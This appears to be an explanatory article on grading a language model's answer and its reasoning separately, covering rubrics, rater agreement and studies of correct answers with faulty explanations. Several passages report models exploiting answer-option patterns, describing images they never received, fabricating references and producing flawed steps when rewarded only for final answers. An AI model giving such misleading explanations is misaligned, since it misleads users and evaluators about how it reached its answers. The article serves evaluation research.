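# Grading a Model's Final Answer and Its Explanation Separately: Labels, Agreement Between Raters and Resolving Disagreements

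## What it means to grade an answer and its explanation separately

When a language model answers a question in free text, it usually gives a conclusion and reasons for it, and either can be right or wrong. Evaluators who grade the two separately label each one, instead of giving the whole text a single label or checking only the conclusion. The practice comes from science education, where test designers found that students often pick the right option for a bad reason.

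The *response* is all the free text a model returns to one question. Its *final answer* is the part that states the conclusion the question asked for, and its *explanation* is the part that shows the reader the reasons for that conclusion. A *rater*, who may be a person or a model, assigns one *label* to the final answer and one to the explanation. The labels are correct, partially correct and incorrect, unless the exercise uses other categories. The *rubric* is the written set of rules for choosing each label.

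In an invented example, a shop sells pens at 3 euros each and takes 2 euros off any order of more than five pens. A model has to work out what eight pens cost, and the correct answer is 22 euros. The four responses below, also invented, cover the four possible combinations when the answer and the explanation are each labelled either correct or incorrect.

| Response | Explanation | Final answer | Label for the final answer | Label for the explanation |
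|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight pens at 3 euros come to 24 euros. The order is larger than five pens, so 2 euros comes off. | 22 euros | correct | correct |
| B | Eight pens at 3 euros come to 24 euros. The shop takes 2 euros off every order. | 22 euros | correct | incorrect |
| C | Eight pens at 3 euros come to 24 euros. The order is larger than five pens, so 2 euros comes off, which leaves 22. | 24 euros | incorrect | correct |
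| D | The shop takes 2 euros off each pen, so a pen costs 1 euro and eight pens cost 8. | 8 euros | incorrect | incorrect |

An evaluator who checks only final answers gives A and B full marks and C and D nothing. But a customer who learned the shop's rule from B would expect to pay 7 euros for three pens, and the shop would charge 9. C, on the other hand, contains everything a reader needs to repair it. A single overall grade does not help much, because a rater could reasonably call both B and C partially correct. A developer looking at that grade could not tell whether the model misreads conditions or miscopies its own results, and those faults need different repairs. (With three labels available, a rater might also call B's explanation partially correct, since half of it is right. Where that line falls is up to the rubric.)

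### Correctness, support and faithfulness

People who call an explanation "good" may mean that its content is correct, that it supports the answer given, or that it is faithful to how the model reached that answer. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the pen example, C's explanation is correct but does not support its final answer of 24 euros, while D's explanation is false but does support its final answer.

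*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) reports both patterns in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model gave the right birth dates, 1835 and 1808, but wrongly named Atzerodt. For a question about the length of a manga series, its explanation used the figure for a different series in the passage, 64, and its answer of 64 followed from that error. Ye and Durrett also scored the two properties separately on synthetic questions. When the model wrote its explanation before its answer, 72.8% of explanations were true to the passage and 64.8% entailed the answer. When the explanation came after the answer, the figures were 51.6% and 95.2%. Which format an evaluator would prefer therefore depends on whether they measure only the explanation's correctness or only its support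 for the answer.

The difference matters when comparing published results. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, also sort responses into four cells, but their second dimension is whether the reasoning supports the answer. They remove the final answer from the model's reasoning and ask a rater which of the multiple-choice options the remaining text points to, with "inconclusive" as a further choice. If the rater's choice differs from the model's answer, they count the reasoning as not supporting it. Under that rule, B and D would both pass and only C would fail. Either rule is acceptable, but readers need to know which one the raters followed to interpret a table of "answer and reasoning" scores. A rubric must therefore state whether to label an explanation like C's correct when it is accurate but conflicts with the final answer.

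An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer, which the text alone does not reveal. The model behind response A might have recalled 22 from a near-identical exercise in its training data and composed the arithmetic afterwards, and the text would be the same. Response D contains errors, but it might be an exact record of a bad method. Camburu's definition of faithfulness, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reproduces, distinguishes giving a valid argument for the task from describing the model's own decision process.

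Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and argue that human raters cannot judge faithfulness at all. A rater who already understood how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation, so raters can only judge *plausibility*, meaning how convincing the explanation is to people. They illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, and labelling it "correct" would presumably make the judge trust it more.

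To assess faithfulness, researchers have to experiment on the model instead, and these experiments also have limits. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without looking inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes researchers as assessing faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

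*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports experiments in which one model predicted another's behaviour better when it saw the other model's explanation as well as its answer. For the Qwen family of models, explanations written for the user helped more than the internal reasoning did. This seems good evidence that explanations carry information about how a model behaves, although it does not show that they describe the process inside the model. Raters working from a rubric do not run such experiments. Their two-part grade can settle whether an explanation is correct and, if the rubric requires it, whether it supports the final answer, but not whether it is faithful.

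### From written justifications to two-tier tests

Teachers ran into this problem with multiple-choice tests, which show the marker which option a student chose but not why. Treagust, in *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, credits the remedy to Tamir, who proposed in 1971 that the options include known student misconceptions and that students justify their choice. Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott (2015), in *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students' Misconceptions*, cite a 1990 study in which Tamir found that students who chose the right option could not necessarily justify it.

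Written justifications are slow to mark, however. In 1988 Treagust set out a quicker format, the *two-tier test*. The first tier is a content question with two to four options. The second tier usually lists four possible reasons, made up of the right one and wrong ones that researchers have collected from interviews and students' free-text answers. One item for 14- to 16-year-olds asks whether the compound of magnesium and oxygen can serve as a heat-resistant lining for furnaces. Students can easily guess "True", but they must then pick a reason from a list that includes the right one, strong ionic forces in the lattice, and an attractive wrong one about strong covalent bonds. Students get credit only if both tiers are right, which is one of several possible scoring rules. The format scaled well. Treagust and Chandrasegaran, in *Assessment of students' conceptual understandings in science*,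 describe its use on large random samples of students in Taiwan.

Treagust's two-tier format also drew criticism. Griffard and Wandersee had six college students think aloud while they worked through a two-tier test on photosynthesis. According to Chu et al. (2018), in *Two-tier multiple-choice questions for heat and temperature concepts*, Griffard and Wandersee suspected that the items measured test-taking skill more than knowledge, though Chu et al. point out that the test was intended for secondary-school pupils. The worry is still reasonable, since a student can pick whichever listed reason fits the answer they have already chosen. A language model's explanation is closer to Tamir's written justification than to Treagust's list, because the model composes its own reasons. It has no list from which to pick the right one, but somebody has to read and judge every explanation, which is the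 work Treagust's format was meant to save.

Physics educators supplied names for the two mixed cells. Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, were defending a widely used multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics. They call it a *false positive* when a student picks the Newtonian option for non-Newtonian reasons, and a *false negative* when a student who does think in Newtonian terms picks a wrong option. In the pen example B is a false positive and C a false negative. (Machine-learning researchers use both terms for the errors of a classifier, so "right answer, wrong reason" is often the safer wording.)

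Hestenes and Halloun considered false positives a more serious problem than false negatives. They put the chance of a false negative below 10% and attributed it to carelessness. False positives were harder to remove, because even random guessing gives the right answer one time in five. They concluded that a right answer to a single question is much weaker evidence about a student than a wrong one. Yasuda, Mae and colleagues later measured false positives by adding subquestions to four items of the same test. Among 1,145 Japanese university students, false positives on those four items alone accounted for about 10% of a mid-level student's score.

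### How far a score can fall

Requiring a correct explanation as well as a correct answer can lower scores considerably. Versteeg, Wijnen-Meijer and Steendijk (2019), in *Informing the uninformed*, gave 81 second-year biomedical students four yes/no questions on cardiovascular physiology, each followed by a list of four to six explanations. The students averaged 3.07 out of 4 when only the yes/no answers counted, and 1.57 when the explanation also had to be right.

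The published percentages for each question are enough to work out all four cells:

| Question | Both right | Right answer, wrong explanation | Wrong answer, right explanation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure and ejection fraction | 54.9% | 36.6% | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Cardiac output and blood pressure | 23.2% | 45.1% | 3.6% | 28.1% |
| Transit time through the lungs | 29.3% | 46.3% | 1.2% | 23.2% |
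| Afterload and stroke volume | 45.1% | 25.6% | 1.2% | 28.1% |

(The published figures in the "both right" column add up to 1.53 questions, not 1.57.) On two of the four questions, right answers with wrong explanations were the largest group. There were hardly any wrong answers with right explanations, which fits what Hestenes and Halloun expected.

The transit-time question also shows why a true statement can fail as an explanation. Students had to say whether a red blood cell takes less time to pass through the lungs than through the rest of the body. It does, because the lungs hold less blood. Some students (11.1%) correctly answered yes but chose as their reason that the flow is the same in both circuits. That is true, but equal flow alone cannot explain a difference in transit time. Versteeg and colleagues had warned that any of the listed options might be true in itself, and that the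 task was to choose the one that best explained the answer.

Some of the drop comes from guessing. A student who knows nothing gets half the yes/no questions right by guessing, but far fewer of the combined ones. Versteeg and colleagues correct for this with the formula (score − guess score) / (maximum score − guess score), which lowers 91.5% on the heart-failure question to 83.0%. Summed over the four questions, the corrected scores are about 2.1 for the answers alone and 1.3 for answer and explanation together. The gap shrinks from 1.5 questions to a little over 0.8 but remains statistically significant. The researchers also chose topics on which they knew misconceptions were common, so a large gap is unsurprising. The size of the drop can't be used to predict results for language models, whose rates the next section covers.

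### The order of a grading exercise

Judging an explanation is harder for raters than checking a final answer, and they agree on it less. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, compared native speakers of eleven languages with a model judge (a language model acting as a rater). Their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.93 on whether the final answer was right but 0.09 on whether the reasoning showed one particular fault. Much of the disagreement about the reasoning came from differences in instructions. When Beesetty gave the model the same wording as the human raters, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

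That is a good reason to settle the rubric before the main grading starts. Ovalle and colleagues did something similar. Two expert annotators first read about 100 samples of model reasoning and listed the recurring faults. The team then collected 72 annotations, with two people on each batch. Agreement was 80% on which answer the reasoning supported and about 70% on whether it was coherent. The team checked a model judge against the human verdicts before relying on its labels for some 66,000 responses.

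A full exercise runs in this order:

1. Choose the questions, and write the answer key (the reference answers) and a rubric with separate rules for final answers and explanations.
2. Try the rubric on a small batch and rewrite the rules that raters read differently.
3. Collect the responses and mark off the final answer in each.
4. Have two raters label every response independently. A model judge can take a rater's place once its labels hold up against human ones.
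5. Measure agreement for each of the two labels, before anyone discusses the disagreements.
6. Send the disagreements to a third rater, whose label settles the matter.
7. Report both labels and how often they coincide, together with the agreement figures from step 5.

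## Why a correct answer can come with a faulty explanation, and the reverse

Reading every explanation is the largest part of the work in two-part grading, but it is useful because a correct answer can come with a faulty explanation and a wrong answer with a sound one. This happens for several reasons, and how often it happens varies a great deal between models and subjects.

### Right answers with faulty explanations

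The simplest reason a correct answer can come with a faulty explanation is that the model guessed. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40 from five options each. It will get about 8 of the 40 right, so about 8 of its 68 correct answers (12%) will be lucky guesses. With two options per question, it would guess about 20 right, and a quarter of its 80 correct answers would be lucky. If the evaluator asks for explanations, the model will usually write them for the lucky answers too, even though it had no real reasons for choosing them.

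A model can also do better than guessing on a multiple-choice test without knowing the answers. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image, and withheld the images. Guessing at random among the five options would give 20%, but OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 37.7%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20%. GPT-5 had apparently been relying on familiar pairings of questions and options. GPT-4o, an older model, had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it mostly refused to answer, though that seems the most sensible response to a missing image.

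A model can also find a pattern that fits every case it has seen but differs from the one the question is about. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. The answer to one puzzle depends on which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom of the stack. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the examples, presumably because a covered shape has cells missing, and it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail if the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle than the others did.

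A model can reach a correct answer through a faulty explanation when its errors cancel out. In an invented example, a model must work out the length of a train journey that starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:10. It writes that 9:40 to 10:00 is 30 minutes and 10:00 to 11:10 is 60 minutes, for a total of 90. The total is correct because the first figure is ten minutes too high and the second is ten minutes too low.

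A false statement in an explanation sometimes doesn't affect the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gives the correct answer, 12. A reader can guess what it should have written, but a rater who follows the rubric strictly has to mark the sentence as false.

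A model may also recall the correct answer and then invent reasons for it. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might remember from its training that the answer is Canberra, but explain that a capital is always the country's largest city. Gu and colleagues note that many benchmark questions are public, so models may have memorised some of them. They also found that models sometimes gave the right diagnosis while describing an image they had never received. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, which evaluated GPT-5 on a postgraduate orthopaedics examination, found a milder form of this problem. The reasoning behind GPT-5's correct answers was usually good, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented.

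Knowing the correct answer sometimes helps a model slightly, but an evaluator can't count on it to produce a sound explanation. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* by giving four models the correct answer in advance. When the models had to spot faulty steps in a solution, having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the models wrote their own explanations, all four scored higher on one set of questions, but scores showed no consistent change on two others.

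Training can make the problem worse. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to solve grade-school word problems in two ways. In the first, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it further on those that ended in the right number, regardless of the steps, so a solution like the one about the masks would not be penalised. In the second, they trained the model on solutions written by people. The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second. Raters then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each version and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first version's solutions and 11.4% of the second's.

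Those two percentages are averages over raters who often disagreed. Counting only errors that both raters marked gives 7.9% and 4.8%. Counting errors that either rater marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%. The first figure is higher in both cases, but the ranges overlap heavily.

But rewarding answers does not always have this effect. Uesato and colleagues also trained a second model to score solutions, using only whether the final answer was right. When it judged individual steps, it agreed with human labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to check the steps, perhaps because that was easier than working out the answer. With its help, the best version of the main model used wrong steps in only 3.4% of its correct solutions, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. The researchers warn that mathematics is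 a favourable case, since wrong steps seldom lead to the right number. In other subjects, they expect rewards for final answers to do less to produce sound reasoning.

### Wrong answers with sound explanations

When a correct explanation comes with a wrong answer, the model has often slipped at the very end. In the pen example, response C worked out 22 euros and then gave 24 as its answer. The slip may be only in the format. In ConceptARC, a solver had to return its grid as rows of numbers in a set layout, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes added brackets or commas. It scored 60.2% on text versions of the puzzles under the strict rule and 72.5% when Beger and colleagues accepted other layouts. Most other models' scores changed little.

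A model may also state a rule correctly and fail to apply it. For example, a response might explain that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, and then call 1900 a leap year. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), a study of questions about brain images, found a similar problem in medical responses. Annotators attributed 51% of wrong answers to the model drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct description of the image. Not all of these explanations count as sound, because the step from findings to diagnosis is part of the explanation. A rater with three labels would probably call many of them partially correct.

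In other cases the response and the key are based on different standards. Suppose a question asks whether "car" and "vehicle" are synonyms, and the key is based on a thesaurus that lists them together. A model that answers "no", because a lorry is a vehicle but not a car, has applied a stricter standard than the key's. If the key required synonyms to be interchangeable everywhere, a model that answered "yes", because people often use either word for the same thing, would be too lax. In both cases the model's reason is true. Medical exam questions also leave room for this kind of dispute. According to *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, the evaluators classed most of Google's Gemini 3 Pro's errors as clinically reasonable answers.

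Finally, a wrong answer key can produce both kinds of mixed result. If a key gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that answered Canberra and explained why would receive "incorrect" for its answer and "correct" for its explanation. A model that answered Sydney would receive the opposite labels.

It is hard to say how common wrong keys are. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, which covers Spanish entrance examinations for health specialties, a model judge attributed 12 of 253 wrong answers (4.7%) to flawed questions or keys, but no clinician checked its labels. Some keys are settled by discussion. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, had no official key, so three experienced radiologists agreed on the answers together. They could not agree on 2 of the 96 questions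 from 2025 and left those out. An evaluator who suspects the key is wrong should start with responses whose answer is labelled "incorrect" and whose explanation is labelled "correct".

### How often the labels differ

In competition mathematics, a model can reach the right final answer with an invalid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) asked models for full solutions to 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark of 2025 contest problems that ask only for a final answer. It kept the solutions whose final answer was right, running a model again where necessary, and judges with olympiad experience then decided whether each proof was valid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

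Dekoninck and colleagues also write that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This figure fits the reported accuracy loss of "almost 30%" much better as a share of all o3's answers than as a share of its correct ones. If it were a share of correct answers, requiring a proof would have reduced o3's accuracy by 40.5%. A share of all answers would mean that accuracy fell to 59.5% from about 85%, or from just under 90% if "almost 30%" means percentage points. With either starting accuracy, roughly two-thirds of o3's correct answers had a valid proof.

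A proof is a demanding kind of explanation, and the contests don't require one. A human contestant can also score by spotting a pattern and trusting it. The judges tolerated small omissions, though, and some of the faults they found across the whole corpus were serious. For example, Grok 3 Mini, a small model, had to prove a statement about every triangle with three acute angles. It checked the equilateral case and a few numerical examples, and attributed the discrepancies to rounding. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions from the whole corpus, models stated only 114 times that they had failed to solve the problem, and all but five of those statements came from o3. On the MathArena problems, invalid proofs were more common for harder problems and for geometry, so the loss also depends on which questions an evaluator chooses.

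#### ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues studied both kinds of mismatch in one experiment, first published in 2025 and later revised. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 ConceptARC tasks, which cover 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each model had to return a finished grid and a rule in words. The models received each grid as a table of numbers in text mode, with each number standing for a colour, and as a picture in visual mode. The researchers compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study, where everyone saw pictures.

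There are three main labels for the rules. A rule is *correct-intended* if it captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, *correct-unintended* if it fits all the examples through a different pattern, and *incorrect* if it doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote exactly that rule, so it was correct-intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule was correct-unintended because it fitted the examples, even though it then produced the wrong grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which was incorrect because it failed on some of the examples.

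One team member labelled each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure. To test how reliable such labels are, four annotators independently labelled 192 of the rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.70, which is respectable for a judgement of this kind.

The published percentages for o3, working at medium effort and with access to Python, give the following shares of all 480 tasks:

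| Label for the rule | Text, right grid | Text, wrong grid | Visual, right grid | Visual, wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | 55.0% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Correct-unintended | 15.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% | 12.9% |
| Incorrect | 4.8% | 8.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% |
| Not classifiable | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 5.8% |

In text mode, o3 produced the right grid in 75.6% of tasks, slightly more than the 73% for people. But about 27% of those right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for people. In visual mode, by contrast, o3 produced the right grid in only 29.2% of tasks but gave the intended rule in 40.0%, and about half of those intended rules came with a wrong grid. Many of these failures seem to be visual errors, since o3 often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. An evaluator who looked only at the grids would overrate o3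 in text mode and underrate it in visual mode.

The gap between o3's 27% and people's 7% is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. The earlier study collected rules only from people who got the grid right, and the researchers could not classify 18.8% of those rules. Excluding the unclassified rules raises the human figure to about 9%. If all of them were faulty, which is unlikely, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw the grids as pictures while o3 read them as numbers, and nobody has tested whether people reading numbers would take the same shortcuts.

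Whether an unintended rule is a fault is also debatable. Beger and colleagues do not consider such rules incorrect, only out of line with the concepts the puzzles were meant to test. If a rubric counted only rules that fail on the examples as faulty, o3's share of right grids with a faulty rule would drop from 27% to 6%, and the human share would be 4%. Nearly all of the difference between o3 and people therefore depends on whether unintended rules count as faults. Counting them against a model makes sense if the aim is to find out whether it has grasped a concept, but less sense if the task was just to find any rule that fits.

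Across all settings, more than 90% of the grids matched the rule the model had stated, and Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules reflect how the models solved the tasks. But a match doesn't establish that the model used the rule to produce the grid. The labels for individual tasks also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, the overall percentages stayed stable, but an individual task received the same rule label in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. Percentages for a whole test are therefore much safer to quote than a judgment about how a model handles a single task.

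#### Medical images

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early study in medicine. It tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step. A physician from the relevant specialty labelled each part correct, partially correct or incorrect.

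GPT-4V chose the right option in 81.6% of cases, against 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. But 35.5% of its right answers had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. That is about 60 of roughly 169 right answers, so the answer and the explanation were both right in about 109 of 207 cases, or 53%. Flaws were most common in the image descriptions (27.2% of right answers), followed by the reasoning (12.4%) and the medical knowledge (8.9%). Nobody graded the physicians' explanations, so there is no human figure to compare with the 53%.

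Some flaws are also more serious than others. In one response GPT-4V counted three CT images when there were two, and in another it failed to rule out a condition with similar signs but a very different cause. Only one physician labelled each case in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had more physicians label the 34 internal-medicine cases, agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for the reasoning but only 0.47 for the image descriptions, where most of the flaws were. In specialties where the physician answered more questions correctly, the physician also tended to find more flaws, which suggests that the weaker physicians missed some.

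Newer models do better, though unevenly. Miki and colleagues tested models released in November 2025 on a Japanese radiology examination, and two radiologists rated from 1 to 5 how well each response described the findings in the images. GPT-5.1 answered 19 of the 94 questions from 2025 wrongly, but 34 of its descriptions had an average rating of 2.5 or lower, so at least 15 of its 75 right answers came with a poor description. The same subtraction gives at least 8 of 75 for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 2 of 83 for Gemini 3 Pro. The true counts are higher if any wrong answers had good descriptions. GPT-5.1 got 73 of the questions right without seeing the images, which may explain how it could describe them badly and still answer correctly.

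One of these questions concerned a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst that contained a nodule resembling cancer. All four models in the study correctly chose a benign cyst, so grading only the final answers would have given them the same mark. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't mention the nodule in their explanations, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Gemini 3 Pro described the nodule and explained why cancer was unlikely.

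Reading images was also the main difficulty in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two experts checked 202 steps from explanations of 50 cases and found errors in 44 steps, 34 of which involved misreading an image. Their labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, perhaps because a single step is easier to judge than a whole explanation.

The best evidence that good answers usually come with good explanations is in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which scored ten models on both diagnosis and clinical reasoning. Over 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. The study concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching. That conclusion seems too strong, because a response had to resemble an expert panel's reasoning to score well on reasoning,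 and a response that reaches the panel's diagnosis will tend to resemble its reasoning too. But the result does suggest that for some tasks, labeling explanations separately would seldom change the ranking of models. All the models in these studies now have successors, which may well give faulty explanations less often.

### When only the answer matters

For some uses, there is no good reason to look for faults in the explanation of a correct answer. If a model says that 8,633 is 89 times 97, the user can check by multiplying the two numbers, and a muddled account of how the model found them does no harm. Uesato and colleagues similarly consider final answers a fairly complete measure where somebody can check them quickly and reliably. They give question answering as a case where this fails, because users can hardly rely on an answer without seeing its sources.

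People who act on advice usually can't check the answer themselves, so they use the explanation to decide whether to trust it and what to do next. A doctor who read only that the ovarian cyst was benign would not learn that it contained a nodule worth following up. A model that gets the diagnosis right may also handle the steps around it badly. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 clinical cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the other conditions a doctor should consider. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* also reports that nearly every model was less accurate on questions about which tests to order than on the final diagnosis. These were separate questions, not explanations of the diagnosis, but patients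 depend on those steps too.

In teaching, the learner learns mostly from the explanation. Response B in the pen example gave the right total but would teach a pupil the wrong rule. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* raises the same worry about trainee surgeons, who may absorb false claims from made-up references. A correct explanation with a slip in the last line could well help a learner more than a right answer with a bad reason.

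The objection also fails when a right answer is taken as evidence that the model will succeed on new cases, as it is in most benchmarks. The ConceptARC figures provide a rough test. In text mode, o3's intended rules led to the right grid 96% of the time, while its unintended rules, which fitted all the examples equally well, did so only 55% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures work out to about 95% and 54%. Part of this gap is built into the puzzles, because the designers' concept determines the right grid and any other rule succeeds only when it happens to produce the same one. Harder puzzles may also push models towards unintended rules. Still, the rule's label helped considerably to predict whether the next grid would be right.

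Experiments that alter familiar questions give similar evidence. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 medical questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although the researchers say some of the new images may have been harder to read. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, another team replaced the correct option in 68 questions with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of four older models, including GPT-4o, fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

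When Uesato and colleagues tested their models on a different and harder set of mathematics problems, all of them got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, and the kind of training made no noticeable difference. Models that had made fewer faulty steps on the original problems did not answer the new ones better. The case for labeling explanations separately is therefore stronger for advice and teaching, where people use the explanation as well as the answer, than for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

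An evaluator who is still unsure whether grading explanations is worth the time can start with a sample. Reading the explanations for 100 randomly chosen right answers is enough to distinguish a model with a fault rate near 8% from one with a rate near 30%. Including some wrong answers would also help reveal errors in the answer key.

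## Defining the labels for the final answer

The label for a final answer can be wrong even when the key is correct. Raters differ over which words in a response are the answer, whether "3,200 metres" matches a key of "3.2 km", and how to label an answer that leaves something out. Some of these decisions can change a published score a great deal, even though they look trivial compared with judging an explanation. A rubric can settle most of these decisions before grading starts.

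### Finding the final answer

Raters should copy out the final answer before they compare it with the key. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) instructs a model judge to write down the key and the answer it has extracted, then write a comparison of the two before giving a verdict. The same order would probably help human raters, who can easily give credit for a result that appears in the explanation but not in the answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asked for the sum of three factors. In all four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead. Its final answer is incorrect, like that of response C in the pen example, but the rater can credit the sound work under the explanation.

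The explanation can show what an answer means. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which grades answers to questions about financial reports, allows the supporting text to clarify an answer but not to make up for a wrong one. If a response ends with "24" and the explanation shows that the figure is in millions of dollars, the rater can read it as $24 million.

Many responses do not end in one clear answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for such responses in *SimpleQA Verified*, a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions. They had a model judge grade each response ten times, with its settings adjusted to make the grades vary, and then read the responses whose grades differed most. Some gave the right answer with extra information, or a number close to the right one. In others, it was unclear whether the model had answered.

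The invented responses below, to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", show how a rubric could treat such cases:

| Response | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It could be Sydney, but I think it's Canberra. | Canberra | correct |
| Probably Sydney, though you should check. | Sydney | incorrect |
| Either Sydney or Canberra, I'm not sure which. | none | not attempted |
| Sydney. No, parliament sits in Canberra, so it's Canberra. | Canberra | correct |
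| The capital is Canberra. Answer: Sydney. | Sydney | incorrect |
| I can't answer that without looking it up. | none | not attempted |

The table defines the final answer as the last one the response commits to. The rules for hedged answers and multiple candidates follow Haas and colleagues. Expressing doubt does not change the label, so an evaluator who cares about confidence has to record it separately. A response that lists several candidates and never chooses gets no credit, even if one is right. Otherwise a model could raise its score by listing every plausible answer.

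### Deciding which forms count as the same answer

The reference answer to one question in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). "All real numbers except −4" describes the same set, and so does "x ≠ −4" if x is a real number. Raters should accept all three, unless the question asked for interval notation.

Graders that compare the form of an answer instead of its meaning can reject correct answers. Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, and the answer key gave (√6/18)P, where P is the weight of a ball. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but the benchmark's automatic grader gave it zero. On the two benchmarks where such failures were most common, the physicists attributed 88 of the 130 rejections they examined to grader errors.

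One way to avoid the problem is to ask for numbers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. Many of the answers were formulas, so the researchers supplied values for the quantities involved and asked for the resulting number. They also included values for irrelevant quantities, so that the list would not reveal which ones belonged in the formula.

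*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, includes its full grading instructions, but the worked examples for numerical answers are hard to reconcile. If the answer key is "100 million", then "100.2 million" counts as correct because it agrees to the last significant figure. If the key is "28", in millions, then "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct because it has more detail than the question required. Yet 28.1 rounds to 28 just as 100.2 rounds to 100. Another example, meant to show that a response may leave out the unit, accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m, although the rule about significant figures would reject that answer.

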